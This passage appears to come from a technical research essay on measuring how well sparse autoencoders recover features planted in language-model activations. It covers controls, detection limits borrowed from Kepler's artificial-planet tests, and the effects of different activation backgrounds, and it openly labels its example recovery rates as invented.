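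Unlike random directions, real decoder directions probably concentrate where the host activations vary most, as covariance-matched planted directions do. In the running example with a dominant component, a typical covariance-matched direction has a cosine of 0.56 or −0.56 with that component. If the SAE has latents pointing both ways along the component, such a direction gets a best cosine of at least 0.56 even if it was never planted. The chance level should therefore come from sham directions, which are drawn by the same method but never planted. For example, it could be the best cosine that only 1% of sham directions exceed.

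Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with random decoder directions, some of them matched to the covariance of real activations. These SAEs could serve as a further control. Their decoders can't learn a planted direction, but their encoders can still learn to respond when the feature is present. Their F1 scores would measure how well a latent's firing can agree with the record without the right decoder direction.

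### What knockoffs can certify

Sham directions are decoys for features. One can also make decoys for latents, called *knockoffs*, and Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to decide which latents are relevant to a label. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M. The method has four steps:

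1. Record the value of every latent on every sentence.
2. Generate an artificial copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents, without looking at the labels.
3. Train one classifier on the latents and their copies together, and compute Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its copy|.
4. Select every latent with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

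An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of latents that lose by a wide margin estimates how many irrelevant latents win by a wide margin. With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 latents, which implies that no more than 11 lost to their copies by the same margin.

The method keeps the expected share of irrelevant latents among those it selects at or below q. A latent is irrelevant if it adds nothing to the prediction of the label once the other latents are known. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations, but an irrelevant latent can still correspond to a feature. For example, a latent that reliably detects recipes could be irrelevant to sentiment. The guarantee requires an accurate model of how the latents vary together. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, but latent values are never negative and often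 zero, so the true error rate could be higher than 10%.

When the label is whether the planted feature fires, a valid knockoff test can still select a latent that doesn't represent that feature. Suppose latent A responds to the planted feature and to part of the background, while latent B responds only to that part of the background. Subtracting B from A leaves a cleaner signal of the planted feature, so B helps predict it and the test could select B. In a hybrid test, there is a simpler way to see that B doesn't represent the feature, which is to check that its value on a token is the same with and without the feature. Knockoffs are more useful for natural labels, where the experimenter can't remove the feature and compare.

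### Seeds, data and rare features

Whether an SAE recovers a planted feature may depend partly on its random starting weights. To measure how much these weights matter, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

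Fewer than 1% of latents were unstable in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, compared with 5–12% in TopK SAEs, but the L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, but planted features would show whether the more stable SAEs also get more directions right.

A hybrid test should train several SAEs on each dataset and report how often they recover each planted feature, because the average recovery rate can hide why features are missed. An average of 50% could mean that every feature is recovered in half of the runs, which suggests that the starting weights probably decide the outcome. It could also mean that half of the features are recovered in every run and the rest never are, in which case the outcome depends on something about the features.

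*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) applies a stricter test of agreement between two SAEs. It matches their encoders and decoders separately, and counts a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent, with cosines above 0.7. A planted feature has no true encoder direction because the best one depends on the background. A hybrid test therefore has to compare firing patterns instead of encoder directions.

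*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same strict criterion to compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, each against a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of latents that matched for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
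| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference SAE's, but most BatchTopK latents still didn't match. A short run that reconstructs well is therefore not enough for a hybrid test. The reference isn't a ground truth, though, and some of the agreement with it may come from shared starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting values. Planted directions avoid this problem because they don't come from another training run.

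The amount of data matters most for rare features. A feature with a firing rate of 0.00003 fires 150 times in 5 million tokens and 15,000 times in 500 million. Vafaii and colleagues show that the average gradient for a latent's decoder direction is proportional to how often its feature fires. With plain gradient descent, correcting the same error would take 100 times as long at a rate of 0.00003 as at 0.003. With Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train SAEs, their analysis suggests it would take at least 10 times as long. Both calculations assume that the SAE already detects correctly when each feature is present, which makes the problem easier than in practice.

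Their own method, which compensates for rarity, detected the rarest quarter of the features in SynthSAEBench better than the standard SAEs they tested, over three seeds and with as many latents as features. This is some evidence that standard training misses rare features that an SAE could learn from the data. But the method also infers latent values differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

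A hybrid test could separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of rarity itself. A feature with a rate of 0.001 fires 20,000 times in 20 million tokens, as does a feature with a rate of 0.0001 in 200 million. If SAEs recover both equally well, recovery probably depends on the number of examples. If they still miss the rarer feature more often, competition for latents is a more likely explanation.

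### From counts to a detection limit

For each combination of strength and firing rate, the experimenter counts how many planted features pass the thresholds for direction and firing. Suppose 48 of 64 do, a share of 0.75. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples because it never goes below 0 or above 1, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed share, n is the number of features, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting interval is about 0.63 to 0.84. With the earlier design's 20 features per combination, recovering 15 would give an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. Reaching 64 features per combination takes 16 datasets of 200 planted features, each with four features per combination.

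The interval of 0.63 to 0.84 assumes that the 64 outcomes are independent. Features in the same SAE share its starting weights and compete for its latents, so they may succeed or fail together. If m features share each SAE and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With four features per SAE and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, this reduces the effective sample size from 64 to about 34, and the interval widens to 0.58–0.87. If all 64 features were in one SAE, the effective sample size would be only about 3. Spreading the features over many SAEs is therefore better than planting more in each. The experimenter can estimate the uncertainty directly by resampling whole SAEs, keeping each one's features together.

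The experimenter then fits a curve of recovery against strength for each firing rate. The curve should be allowed to level off below 100%, because an SAE may miss some features however strong they are. If the stated share is 80%, the detection limit is the strength at which the curve crosses 80%. If the curve levels off at 70%, the experimenter should report that there is no detection limit.

#### Kepler's artificial planets

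The Kepler team developed this method much further than anyone has for SAEs. Kepler recorded the brightness of stars, and its software searched for the repeated dips that occur when a planet passes in front of its star. In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) measured how many planets the software would miss by adding an artificial planet signal to the recorded pixels of each of 146,295 stars and running the software as usual. The software recovered 45,281 of the artificial signals, or 31%. That percentage means little by itself, because they deliberately made many signals too weak to detect. The software's nominal threshold was 7.1, and they chose strengths from 0 to 20 on the same scale to cover the range from no recovery to nearly complete recovery.

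They fitted the share recovered with a curve of the form

C(x) = c · G(x; α, β)

where x is the expected signal strength, G is the cumulative gamma distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c is the level at which the curve flattens. For the best-behaved stars and signals, α was 33.54, β was 0.2478 and c was 97.3%. By this curve, the software recovers only about 20% of signals at its nominal threshold. It recovers half at a strength of about 8.3 and 90% at about 10.5. The nominal threshold would therefore have been a poor guide to what the software could find, and the same may be true of theoretical limits such as λ/2 for an SAE.

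The curve also depended on the background. It flattened at 97% for stars with little correlated noise, but at 90% for stars with a lot of it, such as those whose own brightness varied. Averaging over all the stars would have hidden this difference. Christiansen and colleagues credit the discovery to a complementary set of tests, which added about 600,000 signals to each of roughly 100 stars. These signals were added at a later stage of the processing, where each test took less computation. The equivalent for SAEs would be to plant a few features in activations from many layers and models, and a large number in one or two of them.

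The Kepler tests also show how to avoid some mistakes:

- Signals can hide one another. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) explains that after finding a signal, the software removed the observations that contributed to it before searching again. Adding one artificial signal per star kept the artificial signals from interfering with each other, much as planting only a few features per SAE would.
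- Recovery doesn't measure false detections. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII* (2015) points out that the program that vetted possible planets could have achieved perfect detection by accepting everything, but would then have rejected no false positives.
- A curve applies only to the strength scale for which it was measured. *The California-Kepler Survey. III* (2017) used a different definition of signal-to-noise ratio for 3,840 artificial signals and got a curve 15–25% lower. For planted features, the experimenter should therefore say whether the horizontal axis shows raw strength or the signal ratio.
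- A curve also applies only to the software that produced it. Christiansen and colleagues found significant differences between versions and recommend using the curve for the matching version. A detection limit for one SAE type, dictionary size and amount of data may not hold for another.

Adding a planet signal to a star's data doesn't change Kepler's search software, but a new SAE learns its dictionary from the activations that contain the planted features. Planting two hundred features could therefore affect how well the SAE finds another one, so the detection limit needs the earlier check with half as many planted features.

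## Measuring what the real background changes

To find out how much of a detection limit measured in real activations is due to those activations, an experimenter can plant the same features in several hosts and compare recovery. The planted directions, strengths and firing patterns stay the same, as do the SAE's type, size and starting weights, the number of training tokens and the recovery thresholds. Any systematic change in recovery must then come from the host. The comparison also shows whether a hybrid test is worth the extra work, because if the host made no difference, a fully synthetic test would give the same answer.

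### Six hosts

The proposed comparison uses real activations and five surrogate backgrounds, each of which removes something from them.

| Host | How to make it | What a comparison with real activations isolates | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | Record them from the model | – | – |
| Real activations without the first principal component | Subtract the part of each centred activation that lies along that component | The effect of the component | Removing it reduces the background along some planted directions and also frees latents |
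| Gaussian data | Draw normally distributed vectors with the same mean and covariance | Everything except the mean and covariance | Natural features, extreme tokens and curved structure all disappear together |
| SAE reconstructions | Run real activations through an existing SAE and keep its output | The effect of whatever that SAE fails to reconstruct | The data are now an exact sparse sum, which suits the next SAE |
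| Reconstructions plus Gaussian noise | Add noise with the same covariance as the SAE's errors | The effect of structure in the errors | Real errors depend on the activation, but the noise doesn't |
| Synthetic sparse features | Use a generator such as SynthSAEBench | The combined effect of every difference | Almost everything changes at once |

The Gaussian host is especially useful because it has the same covariance as the real one, and the signal ratio depends only on the covariance. A planted feature and the best linear encoder therefore have the same signal ratio in both hosts. If recovery still differs, the covariance can't be the reason.

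Backgrounds with the same signal ratio can differ greatly. Suppose half of the running example's variance of 809 lies along one component. In Gaussian data, every token varies along it with a standard deviation of about 20, which makes a feature of strength 5 planted in that direction hard to detect. In real data, the same variance could come from 1% of tokens with values of about 200, while the other 99% hardly vary along the component. The feature would be easy to detect on nearly every token where it fires. Extreme tokens on the negative side of the planted direction never trigger the feature's latent. But if they lie on the positive side and the feature fires on one token in 1,000, they cause ten of every 11 of the latent's firings, unless the encoder uses other directions to exclude them.

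The experimenter should remove the first principal component before planting anything, because removing it afterwards would also remove part of the planted vectors. In the running example, a typical covariance-matched direction has a cosine of 0.56 with that component, so its feature would keep only 83% of its strength. The experimenter also should not rescale each host to the same total variance. If the component accounts for 45% of the variance, rescaling what is left would raise a planted strength from 5 to 6.7.

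Adding independent noise to the reconstructions doesn't quite restore the original covariance, because real errors are correlated with the reconstructions. One can fix this by fitting a linear prediction of the error e from the centred reconstruction x̂:

e = Bx̂ + r

The experimenter keeps Bx̂ and replaces the remainder r with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. The resulting host has the same covariance as the real activations, so the signal ratios match again.

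### When one component dominates

Real activations can vary mostly along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is *massive activations*, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector, mostly on a few tokens.

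In Pythia-160m, the component's share was above 90% from layer 3 to layer 7 and 45% at layer 10, close to the 50% assumed in the running example. In untrained copies of the model, it was 4–5%. The share also depends on which tokens the experimenter records. At layer 6, it was 88% for passages of 128 tokens but 33% for passages of 2,049. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of each passage reduced the share from 97% to 4%. All six hosts should therefore come from the same tokens, and the experimenter should report the passage length and whether first tokens were included.

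This sensitivity casts doubt on the running example. If 1% of tokens had a length of 200 and the rest a length of 28, the standard deviation of the lengths would be about 17, not 5. The measurements behind SynthSAEBench may therefore have excluded such tokens. If so, 45% could be too high a share for that host.

#### Explained variance can hide most of the error

An SAE can score very well by reconstructing the dominant component and little else. If that component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

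unexplained share outside the component ≈ overall unexplained share / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. At layer 10 of Pythia-160m, the formula implies that the error outside the component is only about 1.8 times the overall error. Hosts with different values of w can therefore be compared on the recovery of planted features but not on explained variance.

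#### How a TopK SAE represents the component

TopK SAEs often use dozens of latents to reconstruct the component, although two could do it, one pointing along the component for positive values and one pointing the opposite way for negative values. Latents that point in other directions can still reconstruct the component exactly if their sideways parts cancel. For example, two latents can point 80 degrees to either side of the component, each with a value 2.9 times its size. Removing one leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which causes an error 2.8 times as large as the original component.

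Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active dictionary. SAEs with different starting weights learned different tiles. Removing a tile does so much damage that tiles dominate rankings of the latents that matter most to the model. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another run.

An L1 penalty discourages tiles because they need larger values than latents aligned with the component. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

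They also tried a *bypass*, which removes the component before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. The results varied by model:

| Measure | Pythia-160m, layer 6 | Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 latents matched in another run | 13% → 83% | 6% → 99.5% |
| All active latents matched in another run | 49% → 47% | 48% → 61% |
| Unexplained variance outside the component | 14.9% → 14.7% | 33.0% → 21.8% |

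These results help predict what would happen to planted features, although agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is correct. In Pythia-160m, the bypass changed which latents ranked highest but did little to improve the dictionary as a whole. Removing the component there should therefore have little effect on features planted in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the gain could be substantial.

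Planted features that fire on extreme tokens should be an exception. On those tokens, about 63 of the 64 latents available to a TopK SAE in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B pointed at least slightly along the component, which left almost no latents for anything else. Only 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens and 2.9% of Pythia-1.4B's were extreme, so a feature that fires at random would lose at most about that much recall, but one that fires mainly at the start of a passage could be lost entirely.

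These are predictions, since Delisle and Tan planted no features. An experimenter could test them by planting some features exactly perpendicular to the component and others partly along it. Removing the component doesn't change the background along the perpendicular directions, so any improvement on the perpendicular features must come from freed latents or easier training. Removing a random direction instead would be a good control. When Delisle and Tan did this with crosscoders, the top latents remained almost as irreproducible as before.

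The same work also helps explain *dense latents*, which fire on a large share of tokens although SAEs are supposed to find rare features. It was unclear whether they were training failures or a real part of the activations. Delisle and Tan cite *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which found pairs of dense latents in Gemma's SAEs that pointed in opposite directions along the first component. Such a pair lets an SAE represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. At least some dense latents therefore reflect a property of the host, so a dense latent found after planting may not have been caused by it.

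### A constant offset can kill latents

A dead latent never fires, so it can't learn a planted feature. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many dead latents to entries of the activation vector that have a large value on every token. Subtracting the mean removes these outliers but not massive activations that vary from token to token. Delisle and Tan's SAEs formed tiles even on centred activations.

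The problem exists before training starts. If μ is the mean activation and w is a latent's encoder weights, the latent's initial input is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, no token can make the latent fire. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ, the length of the mean divided by the overall standard deviation. They derive the share of latents that no token in a large sample can activate:

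share dead at the start = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. The formula gives 42% for γ = 20. With TopK, a latent with positive inputs can also be dead, because latents that point along the mean can keep it out of the top k. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, including protein, genomic and vision models, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 when "dead" meant that a latent's input was never positive, and 0.89 when it meant that the latent never reached the top k.

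Simon and colleagues also tested the effect on known features, using synthetic data with γ = 40. The average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.38 when the SAE had to learn the offset itself and 0.97 when its decoder offset started at the mean. In the first case, the SAE didn't recover within two million training steps. Starting the offset at the mean is equivalent to subtracting the mean from the data, so this is direct evidence that one property of a background can determine whether an SAE learns the right features.

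The effect should be much smaller in the running example. If 40% of the mean squared length is a constant offset, γ is about 0.8, and the formula predicts almost no dead latents. Simon and colleagues found that centring made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia. Centring every host is still worthwhile because it takes very little effort and prevents the offset from affecting the comparison.

Centring the activations doesn't always prevent dead latents. In the genomic model Evo1, four of the 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centring. Whitening the activations removed the problem, so the covariance caused it, not the offset. A Gaussian host with the same covariance should reproduce this failure. If planted features were lost in real Evo1 activations but survived in the Gaussian host, covariance would not fully explain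 the failure.

### Structure beyond the covariance

The Gaussian host also continues earlier research that used control datasets to test whether language models have sparse features at all. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) fitted sparse dictionaries to activations and estimated how many features were active at once. Their preferred score is roughly the sum of the feature values divided by the largest value, plus a penalty for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. For example, five equally strong features with perfect reconstruction give a score of 5.

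Token embeddings from BERT, TinyStories and GPT models scored much lower than Gaussian data, which suggests the embeddings are sparser. But Deng and colleagues used a standard Gaussian, which varies equally in every direction. Data concentrated in a few directions might also score low without containing any sparse features. Delisle and Tan measured large principal components in later layers, so a Gaussian with matched covariance is a much fairer control.

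The score also has a limited range. On synthetic data, it tracked the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. When there are far more features than dimensions, sparse data begin to look Gaussian, and the score may no longer distinguish the two. Even SynthSAEBench exceeds this range, with more than 20 features active at once. Planted features offer another way to compare real and synthetic data, because the experimenter can check directly whether the SAE finds the same features in both.

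#### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

The comparison between reconstructions and real activations depends on what is in the SAE's errors. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that these errors have considerable structure. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, and usually 70–95% of the variance in their squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same tokens. Gaussian noise lacks this structure, so adding it to the reconstructions may not be enough to imitate a real host.

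Engels and colleagues then separated the linearly predictable part of the error from the rest and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the SAE trained on the rest, and its latents were somewhat easier to interpret. They suggest that the predictable part contains more features that the original SAE had not yet learned. If so, those features would compete with planted ones, and Gaussian noise can't reproduce that competition.

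Massive activations probably don't explain most of this structure. Engels and colleagues ignored the first 200 tokens of each passage, where the most extreme activations tend to occur. The bypass also reduced the error outside the first component by less than 5% in all but one (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the nine models for which Delisle and Tan report it.

Engels and colleagues tested their method for analysing errors on three of the proposed hosts. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations with known features, then added controlled amounts of Gaussian noise to these activations and to a second round of reconstructions. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90. When they replaced the reconstructions with sums of random vectors, with about 100 active out of 100,000, the method failed even without noise. Researchers using only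 the random vectors might have rejected a method that works on more realistic data. This is a good reason to compare several hosts, although the experiment doesn't show how the hosts affect the recovery of planted features.

### Reading the results

The recovery rates below are invented. They illustrate what an experimenter could conclude from planting 64 features in random directions and 64 in covariance-matched directions, all with strength 5 and a firing rate of 0.001.

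| Host | Random directions | Covariance-matched directions |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 45% (29) | 20% (13) |
| Without the first principal component | 47% (30) | 45% (29) |
| Gaussian data | 75% (48) | 27% (17) |
| SAE reconstructions | 81% (52) | 38% (24) |
| Reconstructions plus Gaussian noise | 63% (40) | 30% (19) |
| Synthetic sparse features | 92% (59) | 91% (58) |

With these results, tests using the synthetic generator would clearly overestimate this SAE's performance on this model. But we couldn't tell why from the 47-percentage-point difference for random directions, because the synthetic host differs from the real one in many ways.

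Removing the first component more than doubles recovery for covariance-matched directions but hardly changes it for random ones. The obvious explanation is that the component obscures features that point partly along it. If removing it helped mainly by freeing latents, recovery should have improved for random directions too. With only 64 features, the results rule out a large improvement for random directions but not a modest one.

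For random directions, recovery is 30 points higher in Gaussian data than in real activations, even though the signal ratios are identical. Something other than the mean and covariance must therefore make recovery harder in the real host. Natural features could be competing with planted ones for latents, but extreme tokens or curved structure could have the same effect. Planting in real activations after removing the extreme tokens would help separate these explanations. The experimenter should remove the same tokens from the unaltered host's scoring set, so that both recovery rates refer to the same tokens.

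Adding noise to the reconstructions reduces recovery from 81% to 63%, and using real activations reduces it further to 45%. If the noise preserved the full covariance, about half of the gap between reconstructions and real activations would be due to structure in the errors that Gaussian noise doesn't reproduce. This division holds only for these two steps in this order, and it might be different if the experimenter changed something else about the host first.

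The 95% intervals for the 63% and 45% recovery rates overlap (50–73% and 34–57%), but each planted feature appears in both hosts, so the experimenter should compare the results feature by feature. Suppose 16 features are recovered only in the noisy reconstructions and five only in the real activations. A split at least that uneven would occur about 2.7% of the time if the host made no difference and the features were independent. As with the detection limit, the final analysis should avoid assuming independence by resampling whole SAEs, keeping the matching runs from different hosts together.

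With six hosts, 16 datasets per host and three SAEs per dataset, the full comparison requires 288 training runs. The experimenter could begin with the real and Gaussian hosts, which require only 96. If recovery is about the same in both across a range of strengths, firing rates and directions, Gaussian data with the right covariance may be an adequate substitute for real activations when measuring that SAE's detection limit.

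## How planted features differ from natural ones

A model produces a natural feature in response to something in the text, usually alongside related features, and later layers may then use it. A vector added to stored activations has no cause in the text, no related features accompanying it, and no effect on later layers. Some of these differences can't affect an SAE, because it receives only the activation values, but others could make a detection limit misleading.

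The table compares a planted feature with a natural one of the same strength and firing rate, for an SAE trained on stored activations. The tests and remedies are proposals.

| Difference | Likely effect on recovery | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cause in the text | Probably too easy, though it could be too hard | Predict the firing from the host activation | Make firing depend on the text |
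| Added regardless of other features | Too easy, with a small effect the other way for TopK | Count which natural latents fire with it | Let it replace a natural feature |
| Changes the activation's length | Almost none | Predict the firing from length alone | Restore the original length |
| Exactly linear | Too easy | Vary the direction and see how far recovery falls | Vary direction and strength between firings |
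| Unused by the model | None, unless the SAE has to preserve the model's output | Insert it in the running model | Train it into the weights |

### No cause in the text

When a planted feature fires at random, nothing else in the activation indicates whether it is present. Natural features are usually partly predictable from other information in the activation. For example, a feature for reported speech is more likely to be present if the activation also indicates that the token is inside a quotation.

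Such clues can make a natural feature easier to detect. In the running example with an even background, a feature of strength 5 that fires on one token in 1,000 is more likely to be present than absent once the activation along v exceeds 3.95. A latent with that threshold detects 85% of the feature's firings. If the feature instead fires on 9% of quotation tokens, the best threshold inside quotations drops to 2.99, and the latent detects 97.5% of the firings there. An encoder can make this adjustment by giving the latent a positive weight on the direction that indicates a quotation.

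The same association can also lead the SAE to learn one combined latent for the quotation and the feature, as in the earlier example. This effect is probably the larger of the two. If so, planting features by coin flip makes them too easy to recover, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

The experimenter can test how unrealistic the firing is by training a classifier to predict from h alone whether the planted feature fires. If coin flips determine the firing, the classifier should do no better than chance, and anything better would reveal a mistake in the code. For comparison, the experimenter can take natural latents from an SAE trained on the unaltered host, subtract each latent's own contribution from the activations, and predict its firing from what remains. Planted features are more realistic if their firing depends on the text enough for the classifier to predict it about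 as well as it predicts the firing of natural latents.

### Added regardless of other features

Natural features often exclude one another. For example, a model that represents a word as French usually doesn't also represent it as German. A planted feature is added without removing any of the features already present. This makes the planted feature easier to separate from the others, although a TopK SAE has to represent one more feature than usual with its K active latents.

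Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues investigated whether relationships between features matter to a model in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took the latents that were active in a real activation, replaced them with others, and kept the original values. They chose the replacements in three ways:

- at random
- from latents with similar firing rates
- so that the strongest latent had a similar firing rate to the original and the others had the same cosines with it as in the real activation

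They then moved a real activation step by step towards each artificial one and recorded the step at which GPT-2's final-layer activation changed fastest. They did the same for moves towards other real activations. The table shows the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these steps for artificial and real targets, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

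| Moving towards | Steps of fixed length | Steps of 1% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| A Gaussian point with the real mean and covariance | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Latents chosen at random | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents with similar firing rates | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents with matched firing rate and cosines | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With steps of fixed length, the artificial activations closely resembled real ones only when both firing rates and geometry matched. But these activations were also nearer to the starting point than those matched only on firing rates, so the change came sooner. When each step covered 1% of the distance, most of the advantage disappeared, and latents chosen at random did slightly better than the matched ones. The evidence that geometry matters is therefore weaker than it appears in the first column, and it comes from a single early layer of a small model.

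A hybrid test avoids part of this problem because the host's own features keep their natural relationships, and only those between planted and natural features are missing. The experimenter can check for these missing relationships by measuring how much more often each natural latent fires when the planted feature does. If coin flips decide when the planted feature fires, this ratio should be about 1 for every latent, whereas a natural latent probably has some partners with much higher ratios and others with much lower ones.

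One remedy is substitution. On some of the planted tokens, the experimenter uses a frozen SAE to subtract the contribution of a natural latent before adding the planted vector:

x′ = h − fd + av

Here f is the natural latent's value and d is its decoder direction. The planted feature then excludes a natural one, as many natural features exclude each other. But the frozen SAE's estimate of d or f may be slightly wrong, and the subtraction then leaves an artificial residue that a new SAE could learn to detect. Running the subtraction without planting anything would show how serious this problem is.

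### A change in length

As calculated earlier, planting a vector at right angles to the host activation makes the activation only slightly longer. In the running example, given one planted and one clean token, picking the one with the longer activation would correctly identify the planted token about 53% of the time at strength 5 and about 60% at strength 10. An SAE encoder can't easily use even this difference, because it computes weighted sums of the activation's entries, not its length.

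Rescaling each mixture to its host's original length removes the length clue. At strength 5, this reduces the planted vector to 4.92 and shrinks the host's contribution by 1.6%. The total change still points almost exactly along v, with a cosine of 0.996. At strength 10, the cosine is 0.985. The simplest approach is to leave the length alone in the main test and repeat the test on a few features with this correction.

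### Linear by construction

A planted feature should be easier for an SAE to recover than a natural one, because it adds the same vector every time it fires. A natural feature may vary in strength, point in slightly different directions in different contexts, or need two or more dimensions. A feature for the days of the week, for example, would need two dimensions if the model arranged the days in a circle.

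A calculation with the L1 penalty shows how much easier. Suppose the planted vector keeps its strength of 5 but points in a random direction at an angle θ to v on each firing. A latent along v can reconstruct only the part 5 cos θ, so with λ = 4 learning it saves (5 cos θ − 2)² per firing:

| Angle from v | Part along v | Saving per firing |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.00 | 9.0 |
| 30° | 4.33 | 5.4 |
| 45° | 3.54 | 2.4 |
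| 60° | 2.50 | 0.25 |

At 45 degrees, the saving is about a quarter of that for a fixed direction, so an SAE with few latents to spare might not learn the feature. Planting the same features at 0, 30 and 45 degrees would show how much the detection limit depends on exact linearity.

A realistic angle is harder to determine. The experimenter could choose a labelled property of the text, estimate its direction separately from news articles, fiction and computer code, and measure the angles between the estimates. Each estimate needs enough examples to rule out sampling error as the cause of the angles.

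### Nothing in the model uses it

An ordinary SAE learns from reconstruction error and sparsity, and neither depends on what later layers do with a vector. A planted feature is therefore no harder for the SAE to recover if the model ignores it. The exception is an SAE trained to preserve the model's output.

There is good evidence that models ignore small artificial changes. In the GPT-2 work mentioned earlier, Stefan Heimersheim rotated early-layer activations in random directions while keeping their length fixed. When he started from a real activation, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. He calls this region an *activation plateau*. When he started from Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately.

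A planted feature of strength 5 rotates an activation of length 28 by about 10 degrees. If Pythia-160m behaves like GPT-2, planting such a feature in a random direction would leave the activation well inside the plateau.

Heimersheim suggests that plateaus result from error correction. In superposition, features interfere slightly with one another, so a model would benefit from suppressing small amounts of noise. A random vector has a small effect on many features and looks like noise, while a vector along a real feature should concentrate its effect and leave the plateau sooner. As this would predict, he found that moving an activation towards another real one changed the predictions sooner than moving it in a random direction. He later said he was less confident in this result, because subsequent work with Lee suggested that the choice of random baseline might explain most of it. The plateaus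 may also have a simpler explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on any unfamiliar input.

Plateaus are a more demanding test of realism than sensitivity to direction. Even when Giglemiani and colleagues matched firing rates and cosines, the plateaus around their assembled activations were only about as pronounced as those around random points. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference from real activations. These combinations evidently lack some property of real activations, but it isn't clear which.

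#### When an artificial activation does have an effect

Even if a model responds to a planted vector, it may not respond as it would to a natural feature. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied methods that change a model's activations to find out what those activations represent. Three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from each other.

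They built a small network to show why this can mislead. It has three hidden units and distinguishes two classes, A and B. On natural inputs from class A, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third never is. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation changes the answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two kinds of B input, the addition leaves only the third unit active. The experiment appears to confirm that the average difference is how the network represents class A, although the network reached that answer by a route it never naturally uses.

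The altered activation can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, it produces a third answer once a context signal exceeds 0.75, whereas natural inputs would need a signal of 1. Testing an intervention in a few contexts may therefore miss its side effects.

Some departures from the natural distribution are harmless. If later layers cancel out a change, it can't affect conclusions about the model's output. When the experimenter plants features in stored activations, no later layers run, so the features can't act through hidden routes in those layers.

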